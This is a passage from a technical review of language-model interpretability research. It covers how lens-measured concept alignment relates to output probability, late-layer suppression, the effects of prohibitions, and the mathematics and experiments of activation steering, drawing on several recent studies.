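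Such mismatches also occur when the model isn't told to think about anything. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare and lower food costs. They then wrote the start of its reply, choosing the option it had previously rejected. Right after "Option A" or "Option B", the word "BUT" in capitals became prominent in the lens, much more so than when they chose the model's preferred option. The model almost never objected in its reply, and in 88% of cases it argued for the option the researchers had chosen.

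### A word planned for later

A concept can also be a poor match for the next word because the model will only use it later. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model the line "The soldier marched into the night," and asked for a rhyming second line. At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When they replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light". Changing the planned rhyme therefore also changed the word before it.

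At the start of the line, the ranking claim fails if the output means the next token, which is "Prepared", but holds if it means any word in the line. The remedy is to measure output more broadly, for example as the probability that "fight" appears within the next ten tokens. This measure suits the Jacobian lens, which averages over later positions. The intervention claim still holds, but the effect is delayed, since pushing towards "light" made the model write "light" a few words later. This swap is a single worked example, so it doesn't give a success rate for rhymes.

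The delay can extend across a whole message. In one prompt, a user mentions taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and says "all my pain is gone". At the word "is", before the user has asked for anything, the lens on the finished chat model showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". With a safe dose of 1,000 mg, it showed "safely", "safe" and "maximum". In the base model, which had not been trained to act as an assistant, the top words were "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses.

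There was a similar difference on nine prompts in which the user mentions a bereavement. Both models replied with sympathy, and words such as "sorry", "loss" and "grief" rose to the top of the lens in both during the reply. In the chat model, these words tended to reach the top while the model was still reading the user's message, but in the base model they usually did so later. Two models can therefore produce similar words but differ in how early their activations align with them. A threshold that gives good advance warning on one model may give none on another, even if the second is an earlier stage of the same model.

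### A concept that is present but unused

The clearest evidence against the intervention claim comes from an experiment in which the concept ranked high in the lens in every condition but affected the output only in some. Gurnee and colleagues took eight prose passages, each in a language that the text never named. They gave the model different tasks on the same passage and, across the tokens of the question, swapped the lens direction for the passage's language with another. For a Spanish passage and a swap to French, the results were:

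| Task | Normal output | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language, with a French sentence inserted | Yes | Yes |

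The name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often in all conditions. Across the eight passages, the swap changed the answer in almost every trial where the model had to name the language or infer something from it. The swap hardly affected the model's continuations or its detection of a foreign sentence.

The correlation claim could be entirely correct for the continuation task. A high score for "Spanish" goes with a high probability for Spanish words, yet raising "French" in its place did not produce French. Alignment and output are correlated here because both depend on the passage, but the model can continue the passage without this representation.

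The swap covered only the question's tokens, so attention could still retrieve information from the unaltered passage. The null result therefore shows that the model can write Spanish without the representation at those tokens, but not whether a swap throughout the passage would have changed the language. A different direction might also have changed it, such as the average difference between French words and their Spanish equivalents. That is a direction for writing in one language rather than the other, while the lens direction for "Spanish" is a direction for saying the word "Spanish".

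A broader test suggests that next-token predictions often depend little on the best-aligned concepts. At each position, the researchers removed the activation's components along the ten best-aligned lens directions, over a band of layers. They kept the directions for any words among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so the test targeted concepts the model was unlikely to output next. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell nearly to zero. On ordinary text, the same removal changed next-token predictions far less at most positions.

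The effects on other tasks varied just as widely. Performance barely changed on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding an answer in a given text. On translation, summarising and writing sonnets, it fell well below that of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. On school mathematics problems, it fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly, probably because it could read intermediate results from what it had written. How much a highly aligned concept matters to the output depends on the task, and Gurnee and colleagues say they cannot yet predict which tasks need such concepts.

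### A word the model must avoid

A model sometimes has to use a concept to avoid naming it. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model sentences such as "Their trip included croissants, the Louvre, and a climb up the famous iron tower" and prompted it to name either the country described or a different country. They kept 63 items of this kind on which the model gave the implied answer a probability of at least 85% when it had to name it and at most 15% when it had to avoid it. They then removed the activation's component along the implied concept's lens direction, at one of two depths.

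Removing the concept "France" between 75% and 92% of the model's depth made the word less likely under both questions, as the intervention claim predicts. Removing it between 38% and 54% had hardly any effect when the model had to name the country, but raised the probability of "France" about fivefold when the model had to avoid naming it. Removing another concept of the same category, with a perturbation of the same size, had a much smaller effect.

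The middle layers plausibly use the representation of France to determine which answer to rule out, so without it the later layers lack the information needed to suppress that answer. In the late layers, the representation of France is close to a representation of the next word to output. The sign of the relation between alignment and probability therefore depends on the depth and the instruction. A better France direction could not eliminate this reversal, and might well strengthen it by removing the concept more completely.

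Telling a model not to think about a concept also raises alignment with that concept. In the copying task, Gurnee and colleagues compared the effects of telling the model to focus on a concept, only mentioning it, calling it irrelevant, and telling the model not to think about it. For concepts such as fruits and for arithmetic, only mentioning the target put it at the top of the lens in most trials, and telling the model to focus on it raised the rate slightly. Telling the model not to think about the target produced about the same rate as mentioning it. Calling it irrelevant produced a much lower rate, though not zero.

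In a separate test with 40 concepts, including the Golden Gate Bridge, the concept reached the top five in nearly every trial, whether the researchers had told the model to think about it or not to think about it. The model copied the sentence perfectly each time. When told not to think about the concept, the chat model also had the word "damn" in the top five in 82% of trials, compared with 30% for the base model. The word never reached the top five when the instruction was to think about the concept. The researchers tentatively take this as a sign that the model registers its own failure, but they haven't shown that the failure, rather than the prohibition itself, makes "damn" appear. A high score for a concept gives an auditor little evidence of whether the model is pursuing it or trying to leave it out.

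Models do sometimes output the forbidden word. An early paper by Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?*, tested this by putting sentences such as "Do not think of Guam" before "The Eiffel Tower is in". With the added sentence, GPT-2, Gemma and LLaMA-2 ranked the false answer above the true one in many more cases, and repeating the sentence up to five times increased the effect. These models are old and mostly small, and the result concerns only their outputs.

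Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, traced the effect through the layers of a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The study asked the model 2,500 questions with one-word answers and told it not to use the answer word. When the word's probability without that instruction was below 20%, the model still used it in 5% of samples. When the probability was 80% or more, the model used it in 44%. The word's output probability before a prohibition therefore helps predict the average failure rate, although individual prompts varied a lot.

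Rana then applied the logit lens to each of the 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27, and compared prompts on which the model's most likely answer broke the rule (failures) with those on which it did not (successes). Through layer 21, the forbidden word had almost no probability in either group. Among prompts where the word was very likely without the prohibition, its probability then rose similarly in both groups at first. In the successes, it peaked around layer 25 and fell to an average of 22% at the output, while in the failures it kept rising to 86%. The lens can therefore rank a word highly shortly before the output even when that word does not become the model's most likely answer.

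To find out which layers carry the effect of the prohibition, Rana reran 250 of the prompts. At the answer position, Rana replaced the activation after one layer with the activation from the same question without the prohibition.

Replacing the activation before layer 18 made almost no difference. In the successes, replacing it after the last layer undid the suppression and raised the forbidden word's probability by 38 percentage points. In the failures, replacing it after layer 24 lowered the probability by 15 points, so the late activations in these cases made the forbidden word more likely with the prohibition than without it.

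Naming the word can therefore backfire, but this explains only some of the failures. The prohibition raised the word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. Part of this difference follows from the definitions, since a prompt counts as a failure only if the forbidden word ends up as the top answer. In another 40% of failures, the prohibition lowered the probability by more than 10 percentage points, but not enough, and in the rest it changed little. Rana also found that the model paid more attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures, but the same was true in 93% of successes, so this pattern can't explain why the prohibition fails.

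### A right answer that loses in the last layers

Late layers can also suppress the correct answer. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters how often a letter occurs in a word. The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often. The base models were right about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered "1" whatever the word, while Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

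The researchers trained a linear probe for each letter to predict its count in a word from the activation at the word's last token. On words left out of training, the probes were more than 80% accurate at most layers, and they could recover the right count even when the model went on to give a wrong one. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy fell below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer, so some of the information seems to get lost between the word and that position.

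Datta and colleagues applied the logit lens to about 100 wrongly answered prompts and tracked the gap between the probabilities of the model's answer and the right one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the gap widened by about 4 percentage points at the second-to-last layer's MLP, 9 points at the last layer's attention and 8 points at its MLP. In LLaMA3.2-3B, nearly all of the late change came from the last MLP, which accounted for about 7.5 points. Larger models and instruction-tuned models showed the same pattern.

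Datta and colleagues conclude that the last layers suppress a correct answer, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the count is readable. They selected prompts that the model got wrong, so the gap between the two answers had to favour the wrong one by the end. That gap can widen because the wrong answer gains as well as because the right one loses. The probes also have an easier task than the model, because each probe reads the count of one letter that the researchers chose, while the model has to identify the letter from the prompt and pass its count to the final position.

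When the direction comes from a probe, the results count against the claim that alignment correlates with output probability. If a model answers "1" to nearly everything, its top answer stays the same whether the probe detects one, two or three. A probe trained on the model's own answers would track the output better, but it would no longer show that the correct count was available. The two probes would measure different things, so neither is simply the better direction.

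### Behaviour without the concept's name

Conversely, a concept can shape the output without its name appearing in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model text with line breaks at a regular width and asked it to continue. The model broke its lines at about the right column, which requires some representation of line length, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Swapping every number in the forties for the corresponding one in the sixties did not move the line break.

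When the researchers asked how long the lines were, the model answered "46" and numbers appeared in the lens at twenty positions. The same swap now changed the answer to "65". When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S", the first letter of any number in the sixties. Eleven passages gave similar results. The model evidently has a representation of length that it uses for line breaks, and it produces one aligned with number words only when the task requires a number.

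Grammar and spelling show the same pattern. When the model was asked for the next word of a passage set in the past, it used the right tense, but "past" never appeared in the lens. The word did appear when the model was asked what time period the events took place in. The model also continued a passage in British spelling with "colour", but the name of the dialect appeared at few or no positions unless the model was asked to identify it.

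The lens direction for "past" is a direction for saying the word "past", which the model is unlikely to do in the middle of a story. Its score is therefore low even when the output probability of past-tense verbs is high. These cases contradict the ranking claim if that score stands for the whole concept of past tense, but a better direction can remove the mismatch. Gurnee and colleagues built a direction from the difference of means between sentences with and without a property, then removed the part that 25 lens directions could reproduce. For tense, the score of the resulting direction rose by six standard deviations on real past-tense sentences, while "past" remained far down the lens's list.

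The two directions also gave different results when the researchers showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was in Python. The lens score for "python" rose, but the difference-of-means score for real Python code stayed close to its usual level. Tests on tense, part of speech and capital letters gave the same result, with 24 examples for each property. The lens score therefore tracked what the model was told to imagine, while the difference-of-means score tracked the actual text. The experiment measured only scores, so it doesn't show whether pushing along the difference of means would change the tense or programming language of the output.

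A name can also be missing from the Jacobian lens because, like "Tchaikovsky", it takes several tokens. Swapping the directions for the first fragments of "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" did not change the model's answer about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer. With directions from the template lens, which covers whole words, the same swap changed the answer from "Russian" to "German". Across 112 such pairs, swaps were much less likely to work for names of several tokens with the Jacobian lens, but not with the template lens. A low score for a name's first fragment is therefore poor evidence that the model isn't using the concept.

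## Whether steering towards a concept raises its probability

Steering adds a positive multiple of the concept direction to an activation, which raises the activation's inner product with that direction in every model and context. Whether the concept's output probability also rises depends on how the later layers turn the addition into logits and on which other tokens compete with the concept's own.

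### What a higher logit is worth

Suppose steering raises one token's logit by 1 and leaves all others unchanged. The token's odds against the rest of the vocabulary then grow by a factor of $e \approx 2.72$, but the gain in probability depends on the token's initial probability.

| Probability before | Probability after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 0.17 |
| 50% | 73% | 23 |
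| 95% | 98% | 3 |

Steering raises the token's log-odds by the same amount in all three rows. A token that starts at 0.1% nearly triples in probability, but the model would still almost never output it. A token that starts at 95% can gain at most 5 percentage points.

In practice, steering changes many logits at once. Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 50%, and steering towards the first raises its logit by 1 and the second's by 2. The first token's probability then falls to 27%, although its logit and the activation's alignment with its concept direction have both risen.

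The same reasoning covers concepts with several tokens. Let $P$ be the concept's probability before the push, $P'$ its probability afterwards, and $\delta_t$ the change in token $t$'s logit. Then

$$\frac{P'}{1-P'} = \frac{P}{1-P}\cdot\frac{A_{\text{concept}}}{A_{\text{rest}}},$$

where $A_{\text{concept}}$ is the average of $e^{\delta_t}$ over the concept's tokens, weighted by their original probabilities, and $A_{\text{rest}}$ is the same average over all other tokens. The intervention claim therefore holds in a given context exactly when $A_{\text{concept}}$ is the larger of the two.

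### The S-shaped response to steering strength

In the simplest case, each unit of steering strength $m$ adds the same amount $a$ to the concept's log-odds. If the log-odds start at $b$, then

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = b + a\,m, \qquad P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+am)}}.$$

The log-odds change linearly with steering strength, so the probability follows an S-shaped curve. With $b = -4.6$ and $a = 2$, strengths of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 give probabilities of 1%, 7%, 35%, 80% and 97%. Raising the strength from 2 to 3 adds 45 percentage points, while raising it from 0 to 1 adds only 6, although both steps add 2 to the log-odds.

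Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found this curve in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked the model whether various statements were something it would say, and measured the probability of the answer that fitted a given persona, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. "Yes" was the fitting answer for half of the statements and "No" for the other half. For each persona, they built a difference of means and added it at the layer where it had the most effect. The prompt also contained up to 128 questions with answers that fitted the persona. Steering and examples made separate contributions to the log-odds:

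$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\kappa},$$

where $N$ is the number of examples and $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\kappa$ are fitted constants. The formula predicted the average probabilities at strengths left out of the fitting with a correlation of 0.98. Because the two contributions add up, the effect of a push on probability depends on the prompt. In the numerical example above, a push of strength 1 takes the probability from 1% to 7%. With enough examples in the prompt to start from 35%, the same push takes it to 80%.

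This is strong evidence that steering can predictably raise a concept's probability under favourable conditions. The formula fits averages over many prompts, so it does not predict steering's effect on a single prompt. Steering usually worked at only one or a few layers, and some models, such as Microsoft's phi-4-mini, showed no clear response. The task also had only two relevant answers, so when steering made one less likely, the lost probability could not go to a third word.

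The relationship was also linear only at steering strengths between −3 and 3 for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the two nihilist personas. At much larger strengths, the probability of the fitting answer moved towards 50%, even when the prompt contained many examples.

Normalisation probably explains part of this. A very large addition makes the original activation negligible by comparison, and later layers rescale their inputs to a standard size. These layers therefore receive almost the same vector whatever the statement is, and the model gives "Yes" some fixed probability $q$. Since "Yes" fits half of the statements and "No" the other half, the average probability of the fitting answer is $\tfrac12 q + \tfrac12(1-q)$, which is 50% for any $q$, even though the activation has a cosine of nearly 1 with the steering direction.

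### When one word overtakes another

A concept with several words can gain probability while some of its words lose it. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved this for a simplified language model in which steering raises each token's logit at a constant rate. Let $g_t$ be that rate for token $t$. Its probability is then proportional to $p_t e^{m g_t}$, where $p_t$ is the probability before steering, and

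$$\frac{d}{dm}\log p_t(m) = g_t - \bar g(m).$$

Here $\bar g(m)$ is the average rate over the vocabulary, weighted by the current probabilities. A token's probability rises only while its rate is above this average. But the average rises with steering strength, because the tokens with the highest rates take up a growing share of the probability, and it eventually exceeds every rate except the highest.

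Suppose steering towards cats raises the logit of "cat" by 2 and the logit of "kitten" by 3 per unit of strength, and leaves all other logits unchanged.

| Steering strength | "cat" | "kitten" | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1% | 6% |
| 1 | 24% | 13% | 38% |
| 2 | 35% | 52% | 88% |
| 3 | 20% | 79% | 99% |
| 4 | 8% | 92% | over 99% |

As steering strength increases, the concept's total probability follows an S-shaped curve, while the probability of "cat" alone rises and then falls. The activation's alignment with the cat direction rises throughout. A researcher who tracked only "cat" would conclude that a strength of 4 was barely better than no steering.

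In the simplified model, the probabilities of words outside the target concept always peak at lower steering strengths than those of words inside it, so moderate steering favours the concept as a whole. Taimeskhanov and colleagues infer that there is a useful middle range, in which the concept is likely but the output is not yet limited to one or two words. The peak comes at a different strength in each context, so no single strength is best everywhere. The proof assumes that the vocabulary divides into separate concepts, that each text contains words from only one of them, and that the model has learned the training probabilities perfectly. Real models meet none of these conditions, but experiments on eleven of them showed the predicted pattern.

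### A small push as a product of three factors

For a small push, the change in a concept's probability has a simple formula. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, derive it for any layer of any model with a softmax output. They begin with the logits. Adding a small vector $v$ to the activation $h$ changes them by approximately

$$\delta = J_h v,$$

where $J_h$ is the table of derivatives from this activation to the logits. The Jacobian lens averages such derivatives over many prompts, but here they belong to one context.

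The softmax converts these changes into changes of probability. To first order, token $t$ gains

$$\Delta p_t \approx p_t\,(\delta_t - \bar\delta), \qquad \bar\delta = \sum_j p_j\delta_j,$$

so a token gains only if its logit rises by more than the probability-weighted average. Now let $r_t$ be 1 if token $t$ expresses the concept and 0 if it does not. Adding up the gains of the concept's tokens gives

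$$\Delta P \approx \sum_t p_t\,r_t\,(\delta_t-\bar\delta) = \text{Cov}_p(r,\delta).$$

The result is a covariance taken over the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its output probability. It is positive if the logits of the concept's tokens tend to rise more than the others. Every covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

$$\Delta P \approx \underbrace{\sigma_p(\delta)}_{\text{capacity}}\;\underbrace{\sigma_p(r)}_{\text{responsiveness}}\;\underbrace{\text{Corr}_p(r,\delta)}_{\text{alignment factor}}.$$

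*Capacity* measures how unevenly steering changes the logits of tokens with non-negligible probability. If steering raises all logits equally, or changes only those of tokens with negligible probability, capacity is close to zero and the output barely changes.

*Responsiveness* depends only on the concept's current probability $P$. Since $r$ is either 0 or 1, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{P(1-P)}$, which peaks at 0.5 when $P$ is 50% and falls to 0.22 at 95% and 0.03 at 0.1%. The table of starting points shows the same effect, since a fixed rise in the logit added the most probability when $P$ started near 50%.

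The *alignment factor* runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well the push's effects on the logits match the list of words for the concept. It does not measure how well an activation aligns with the concept direction, and neither the inner product nor the cosine of $h$ and $v$ appears in the formula. The activation matters only because it determines the derivatives and the current probabilities. An activation may already point closely along the direction for "green" while a further push in that direction has a negative alignment factor.

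As an example of the three factors, suppose the next token is "blue" with a probability of 50%, "a" with 30% and "green" with 20%. The responsiveness of the concept green is then $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8} = 0.4$, whatever the push.

| Logit changes for green, blue, a | Capacity | Alignment factor | Predicted change for "green", per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, 0, 0 | 0.40 | 1 | +0.16 |
| +1, +1, +1 | 0 | undefined | 0 |
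| +1, +2, 0 | 0.87 | −0.11 | −0.04 |

All three pushes raise the logit of "green" by the same amount. A tenth of the push that changes only "green" should add 1.6 percentage points to the probability of "green", and the exact softmax calculation gives 1.65. The push that also raises "blue" has more than twice the capacity, but it lowers the probability of "green".

The formula is less accurate for larger changes in the logit. In the opening examples, it predicts that raising a token's logit by 1 adds 0.1, 25 and 4.75 percentage points to its probability, while the actual gains are 0.17, 23 and 3.1. The predictions have the right direction and rough size, but the formula ignores the curvature of the S-shaped response.

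### How much each factor matters

Shafran and Geva tested the three factors on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They chose 50 concepts, including expressions of trust and geographic locations. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini completed neutral openings such as "The main takeaway is", once expressing the concept and once in an ordinary way. They used these sentences to compute a difference of means for each concept at five depths. They counted a token as expressing the concept if it occurred in the concept's sentences but in none of the ordinary ones. With only 243 ordinary sentences, this rule probably also includes many words unrelated to the concept.

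They then took 16,000 passages of web text, added each concept's direction at one of the last eight positions, and measured the change in the concept's probability at the end of the passage. For each factor, they compared the top and bottom quarters of cases. When capacity was low and the other two factors were high, adding the direction raised the concept's probability by 84% less than when all three were high. Low responsiveness cut the effect by 95%. This is measured in absolute gains, so even tripling a concept's probability from 0.1% to 0.3% counts as almost no effect. When the alignment factor was low, adding the direction could make the concept less likely, and when all three factors were low, it had almost no effect.

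Some of this follows from the algebra, because a product shrinks when one of its factors does. The experiment also shows that the first-order formula still describes pushes large enough to be useful, and that all three factors vary enough in ordinary text to determine the outcome. Cases with exactly one low factor made up 26% to 31% of the comparison, so a single weak factor is a common reason for failure.

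Capacity was concentrated in few directions. At a typical activation, the output was sensitive to the equivalent of about 23 to 47 directions out of several thousand, depending on the model. If 47 directions mattered equally in Llama and the other 4,049 didn't matter at all, a push within those 47 would have about nine times the capacity of a random push. The difference-of-means directions had only 1.9 times the capacity of random ones, and linear probes had 1.4 times. So most of a typical concept direction changes the activation and the alignment score but has little effect on the output.

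Capacity also predicts how much steering changes the output distribution as a whole, but not whether it raises the concept's probability. To second order, adding $\alpha v$ produces a KL divergence of $\tfrac12\alpha^2$ times the squared capacity of $v$. Shafran and Geva found that this estimate closely matched the actual change for 64 random directions at 14 strengths.

### Where the added probability goes

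Responsiveness suggests that steering mostly promotes words that were already plausible. To check this, Shafran and Geva ranked all tokens by their probability before steering, then measured how much of the added probability went to the highest-ranked tokens. At steering strengths that kept the text reasonably fluent, about 94.5% of it went to the top 2.5% of tokens.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 2.5% of the vocabulary contains about 3,200 tokens, enough for most words that could sensibly come next. The result therefore means that steering seldom brings in words that the context had made very unlikely, not that it only reinforces the model's first few choices. Random directions showed the same pattern, which suggests that the limit comes from the context rather than from the quality of the concept direction.

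Stronger steering can overcome this limit. In Llama and Mistral, a substantial share of the added probability went to previously unlikely tokens once the steering strength reached about 10, but by then another language model rated the text as clearly less fluent. In Gemma and Qwen, most of the added probability stayed within the original top 2.5% of tokens even at high strengths. Steering towards a concept that doesn't fit the sentence naturally will therefore often either have too little effect or damage the text.

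Even among likely words, steering may raise the probability of the wrong ones. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) discusses the prompt "He is my", where steering from male to female should move probability from "father" to "mother" and leave "friend" alone. Suppose "father" starts at 70%, "friend" at 29% and "mother" at 1%, and each unit of steering adds 2 to the logit of "mother" and 1 to that of "friend".

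| Steering strength | "father" | "friend" | "mother" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 29% | 1% |
| 2 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 4 | 2% | 34% | 64% |

At a steering strength of 2, the odds of "mother" against "father" have grown about 55-fold, so steering would look clearly successful on a probe for gender. But the main effect on the output is that "friend" has become the most likely word.

Gemma-3-4B showed a similar leak on a sentence ending "what it costs US taxpayers to build and". As the final activation was pushed along a probe that separates plain verbs from third-person ones, much of the probability went to "to" instead of moving from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates".

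They trace the problem to the familiar mismatch between a direction for measuring and one for adding. Their alternative, dual steering, works with the average unembedding vector, in which each token counts in proportion to its probability:

$$\phi = \sum_t p_t\,u_t.$$

Instead of adding the probe to the activation, dual steering looks for an activation whose $\phi$ has moved along the probe. The paper proves that, among all activations with the desired probe score, this one changes the output distribution least, as measured by KL divergence from the original. With dual steering, probability on the Gemma sentence moved directly from the plain verbs to the third-person ones. The method needs a probe that measures the concept correctly, and the theory applies directly only to vectors that feed a softmax, such as the final activation. Within those limits, the work shows that two steering methods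 can reach the same alignment with a probe and have quite different effects on output probabilities.

### The same direction in different contexts

For each activation, the derivatives determine the direction that raises a given concept's tokens most selectively. Shafran and Geva computed this direction in eight neutral texts per concept. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept in different texts were almost perpendicular. In later layers, their cosine stayed below 0.2 for most models. A cosine of 0.2 is still about twelve times the typical value for two random directions with this many dimensions, so the best directions share a component that a fixed concept direction can capture.

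A cosine also counts parts of a direction that hardly affect the output, so the researchers tested the best direction from one text on another. Its alignment factor was less than a tenth of that of the second text's own best direction in early layers, and at most 40% in later layers. A fixed direction therefore loses much of the possible effect, and the effect that remains varies from text to text.

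The effect of a push also depends on its position in the prompt. In one example, the prompt is "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", and the researchers push towards green, the wrong answer. They measure the effect on the probability of "green" as the next word, so responsiveness is the same wherever they push. The last position has the highest capacity, as one might expect so close to the output, but its alignment factor is only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green" seven positions earlier. The higher alignment factor outweighs the lower capacity, so the push at "green" has, to first order, 3.2 times the effect of the push at the last position.

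The researchers also used the predicted effect to choose where to steer while the model was generating text. At each step, they steered only at the quarter of positions with the highest product of the three factors. This scored higher than steering at a random quarter in 19 of 20 combinations of model and layer, by an average of 44% on a measure that combined concept expression with fluency. Steering at the quarter with the lowest product did 15.5% worse than random. The product takes more computation than an alignment score because it requires derivatives for every position at every step.

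Two pushes that are equally close to the ideal direction can have opposite effects on the concept's probability. Suppose that in some context the ideal direction is (1, 0), and a push $(x, y)$ changes the concept's log-odds by $x + 2y$. The pushes (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) both have a cosine of 0.8 with the ideal direction, but the first adds 2 to the log-odds and the second subtracts 0.4.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, propose that steering is erratic because concept directions overlap, and because the part of a steering vector at right angles to the ideal direction helps the target concept in some contexts and its competitors in others. The name comes from picturing the ideal direction as the axis of a cylinder, with favourable and unfavourable sectors around it.

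They tested this with 100 concepts on Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat. For each prompt, they took the ideal direction to be the difference between the activations with and without an instruction to express the concept. They then gradually removed the part of the steering vector that was perpendicular to this difference. Removing all of it aligned the vector perfectly with the supposed ideal. The text then stayed coherent at higher steering strengths, but the concept also needed a higher strength to appear.

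Prompts with similar ideal directions also did not respond alike. Across pairs of prompts, the similarity of their ideal directions had a correlation close to zero (−0.034) with the difference in the strength at which the concept appeared. These experiments used small, older models. They also did not measure output probability, because a language model judged whether the text expressed the concept. The results are stronger evidence that steering varies between prompts than that the cylinder correctly explains the variation. Shafran and Geva's factors account for the same kind of variation with fewer assumptions, since the derivatives and the competing words already differ between prompts.

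### The small part of a concept vector that changes the answer

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also splits concept vectors into lens directions and a remainder, as it does for the two-step questions. To build each vector, the researchers gave Claude the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the name of a concept, recorded its activation just before its reply, and subtracted the average activation over 100 other concepts. They then approximated the vector by a combination of 16 Jacobian lens directions with positive weights. This combination accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance, leaving about 93% in the remainder.

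They tested both parts of the vector, the part built from lens directions and the remainder, with coordinate swaps on the task in which the model thinks of an item from a category and names it. They scaled all changes to the same size so that the larger part had no advantage. Swapping along the part built from lens directions brought the new item into the five most likely outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 88% for pure lens directions and 5% for the remainder.

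A lens part with 6.5% of a concept vector's squared length has a cosine of about 0.25 with that vector, and the perpendicular remainder has a cosine of about 0.97. A push of length 1 along the remainder therefore raises an activation's inner product with the concept vector by about 0.97 times the vector's length, while the same push along the lens part raises it by only about a quarter of that length. Pushing along the remainder increases alignment far more, but it is the lens part that changes the answer.

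Adding a concept direction gave a similar result to swaps. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it noticed. They added the direction while the model read this message. The model named the concept in most trials when they added a pure lens direction, and nearly as often when they added only the lens part of a concept vector. It seldom named the concept when they added the rest of the vector, even at several times the strength.

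The remainder's small effect depended on the lens directions, as it did on the two-step questions. When Gurnee and colleagues held the activation's components along those directions at their original values, the remainder's success rate in the swaps fell from 5% to zero, and its effect on reports of implanted thoughts fell nearly to zero. Apparently, the later layers can sometimes recover the concept from the remainder and write it along the lens directions, and the answer changes only if they do.

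This comparison favours the lens directions in one respect, because they are built to target the output of particular words, which is what the test measured. The remainder could still matter for behaviour that does not involve naming the concept, such as keeping to a tense or a line length. But equal-sized changes along these two parts of the same vector had very different effects on the probability of words that name the concept.

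Successful steering towards a concept may not raise the word's probability at every point in a reply. When the researchers added the direction for "lightning" to the activations for the user's message, the model named lightning where it reported the thought, but not earlier in the reply.

### Concepts that lie on a curve

Steering along a fixed direction moves an activation in a straight line. This is a poor fit for concepts such as the days of the week, whose activations form a circle in several models. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, a straight line from Monday to Thursday passes within 0.22 of the centre, where no day's activations lie.

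Suppose that each day's logit is ten times the inner product of the activation with that day's point on the circle, and that all the unrelated tokens together have the weight of one token with a logit of 5. At Monday's point, the unrelated tokens have a total probability of 0.6%. Halfway along the straight line from Monday's point to Thursday's, the logits of all seven days are 2 or less, and the unrelated tokens' total probability is 89%. At Thursday's point, it is 0.6% again. The activation gets closer to Thursday's point along the whole path, but for part of the way the model is unlikely to name any day.

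Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, observed such effects in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, as well as questions about months, letters and people's ages. They fitted a smooth curve through activation space using the average activation for each answer. Then they moved the activation at layer 28 from one answer to another in 50 steps, either in a straight line or along the curve, and recorded the output probabilities.

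Along the curved path, the probability passed from each day to the next. Along the straight path, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle unrelated tokens sometimes had a higher total probability than any single answer. The straight path's output distributions also strayed further from those the model produces without intervention. Its total deviation was 0.93 for weekdays and 13.49 for ages, compared with 0.34 and 5.21 for the curved path. Across the four tasks, the deviation was about 2.8 times as large on the straight path.

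These figures measure how natural the output is at each step, not whether the target word is the most probable at the end. Both paths end at the same activation, so a straight push of exactly the right length reaches the target as well as a curved one. Problems arise when the push is too short or too long, which is likely when a researcher adds the same amount in every context. Fitting a curved path also requires a concept whose values have a known order, with enough examples of each value. This is easy for weekdays but harder for a concept such as deceit.

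## Whether alignment measured in advance predicts steering success

Researchers who want to steer a model towards a concept usually find a workable direction and layer by trial and error. An alignment score takes little computation, so it would save effort if it predicted where steering will raise the concept's probability. Findings from 2026 conflict, partly because the studies tried to predict different things: which concepts a model will respond to, which layer to steer at, or which of several directions for one concept to use.

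### A forecast from the logit lens

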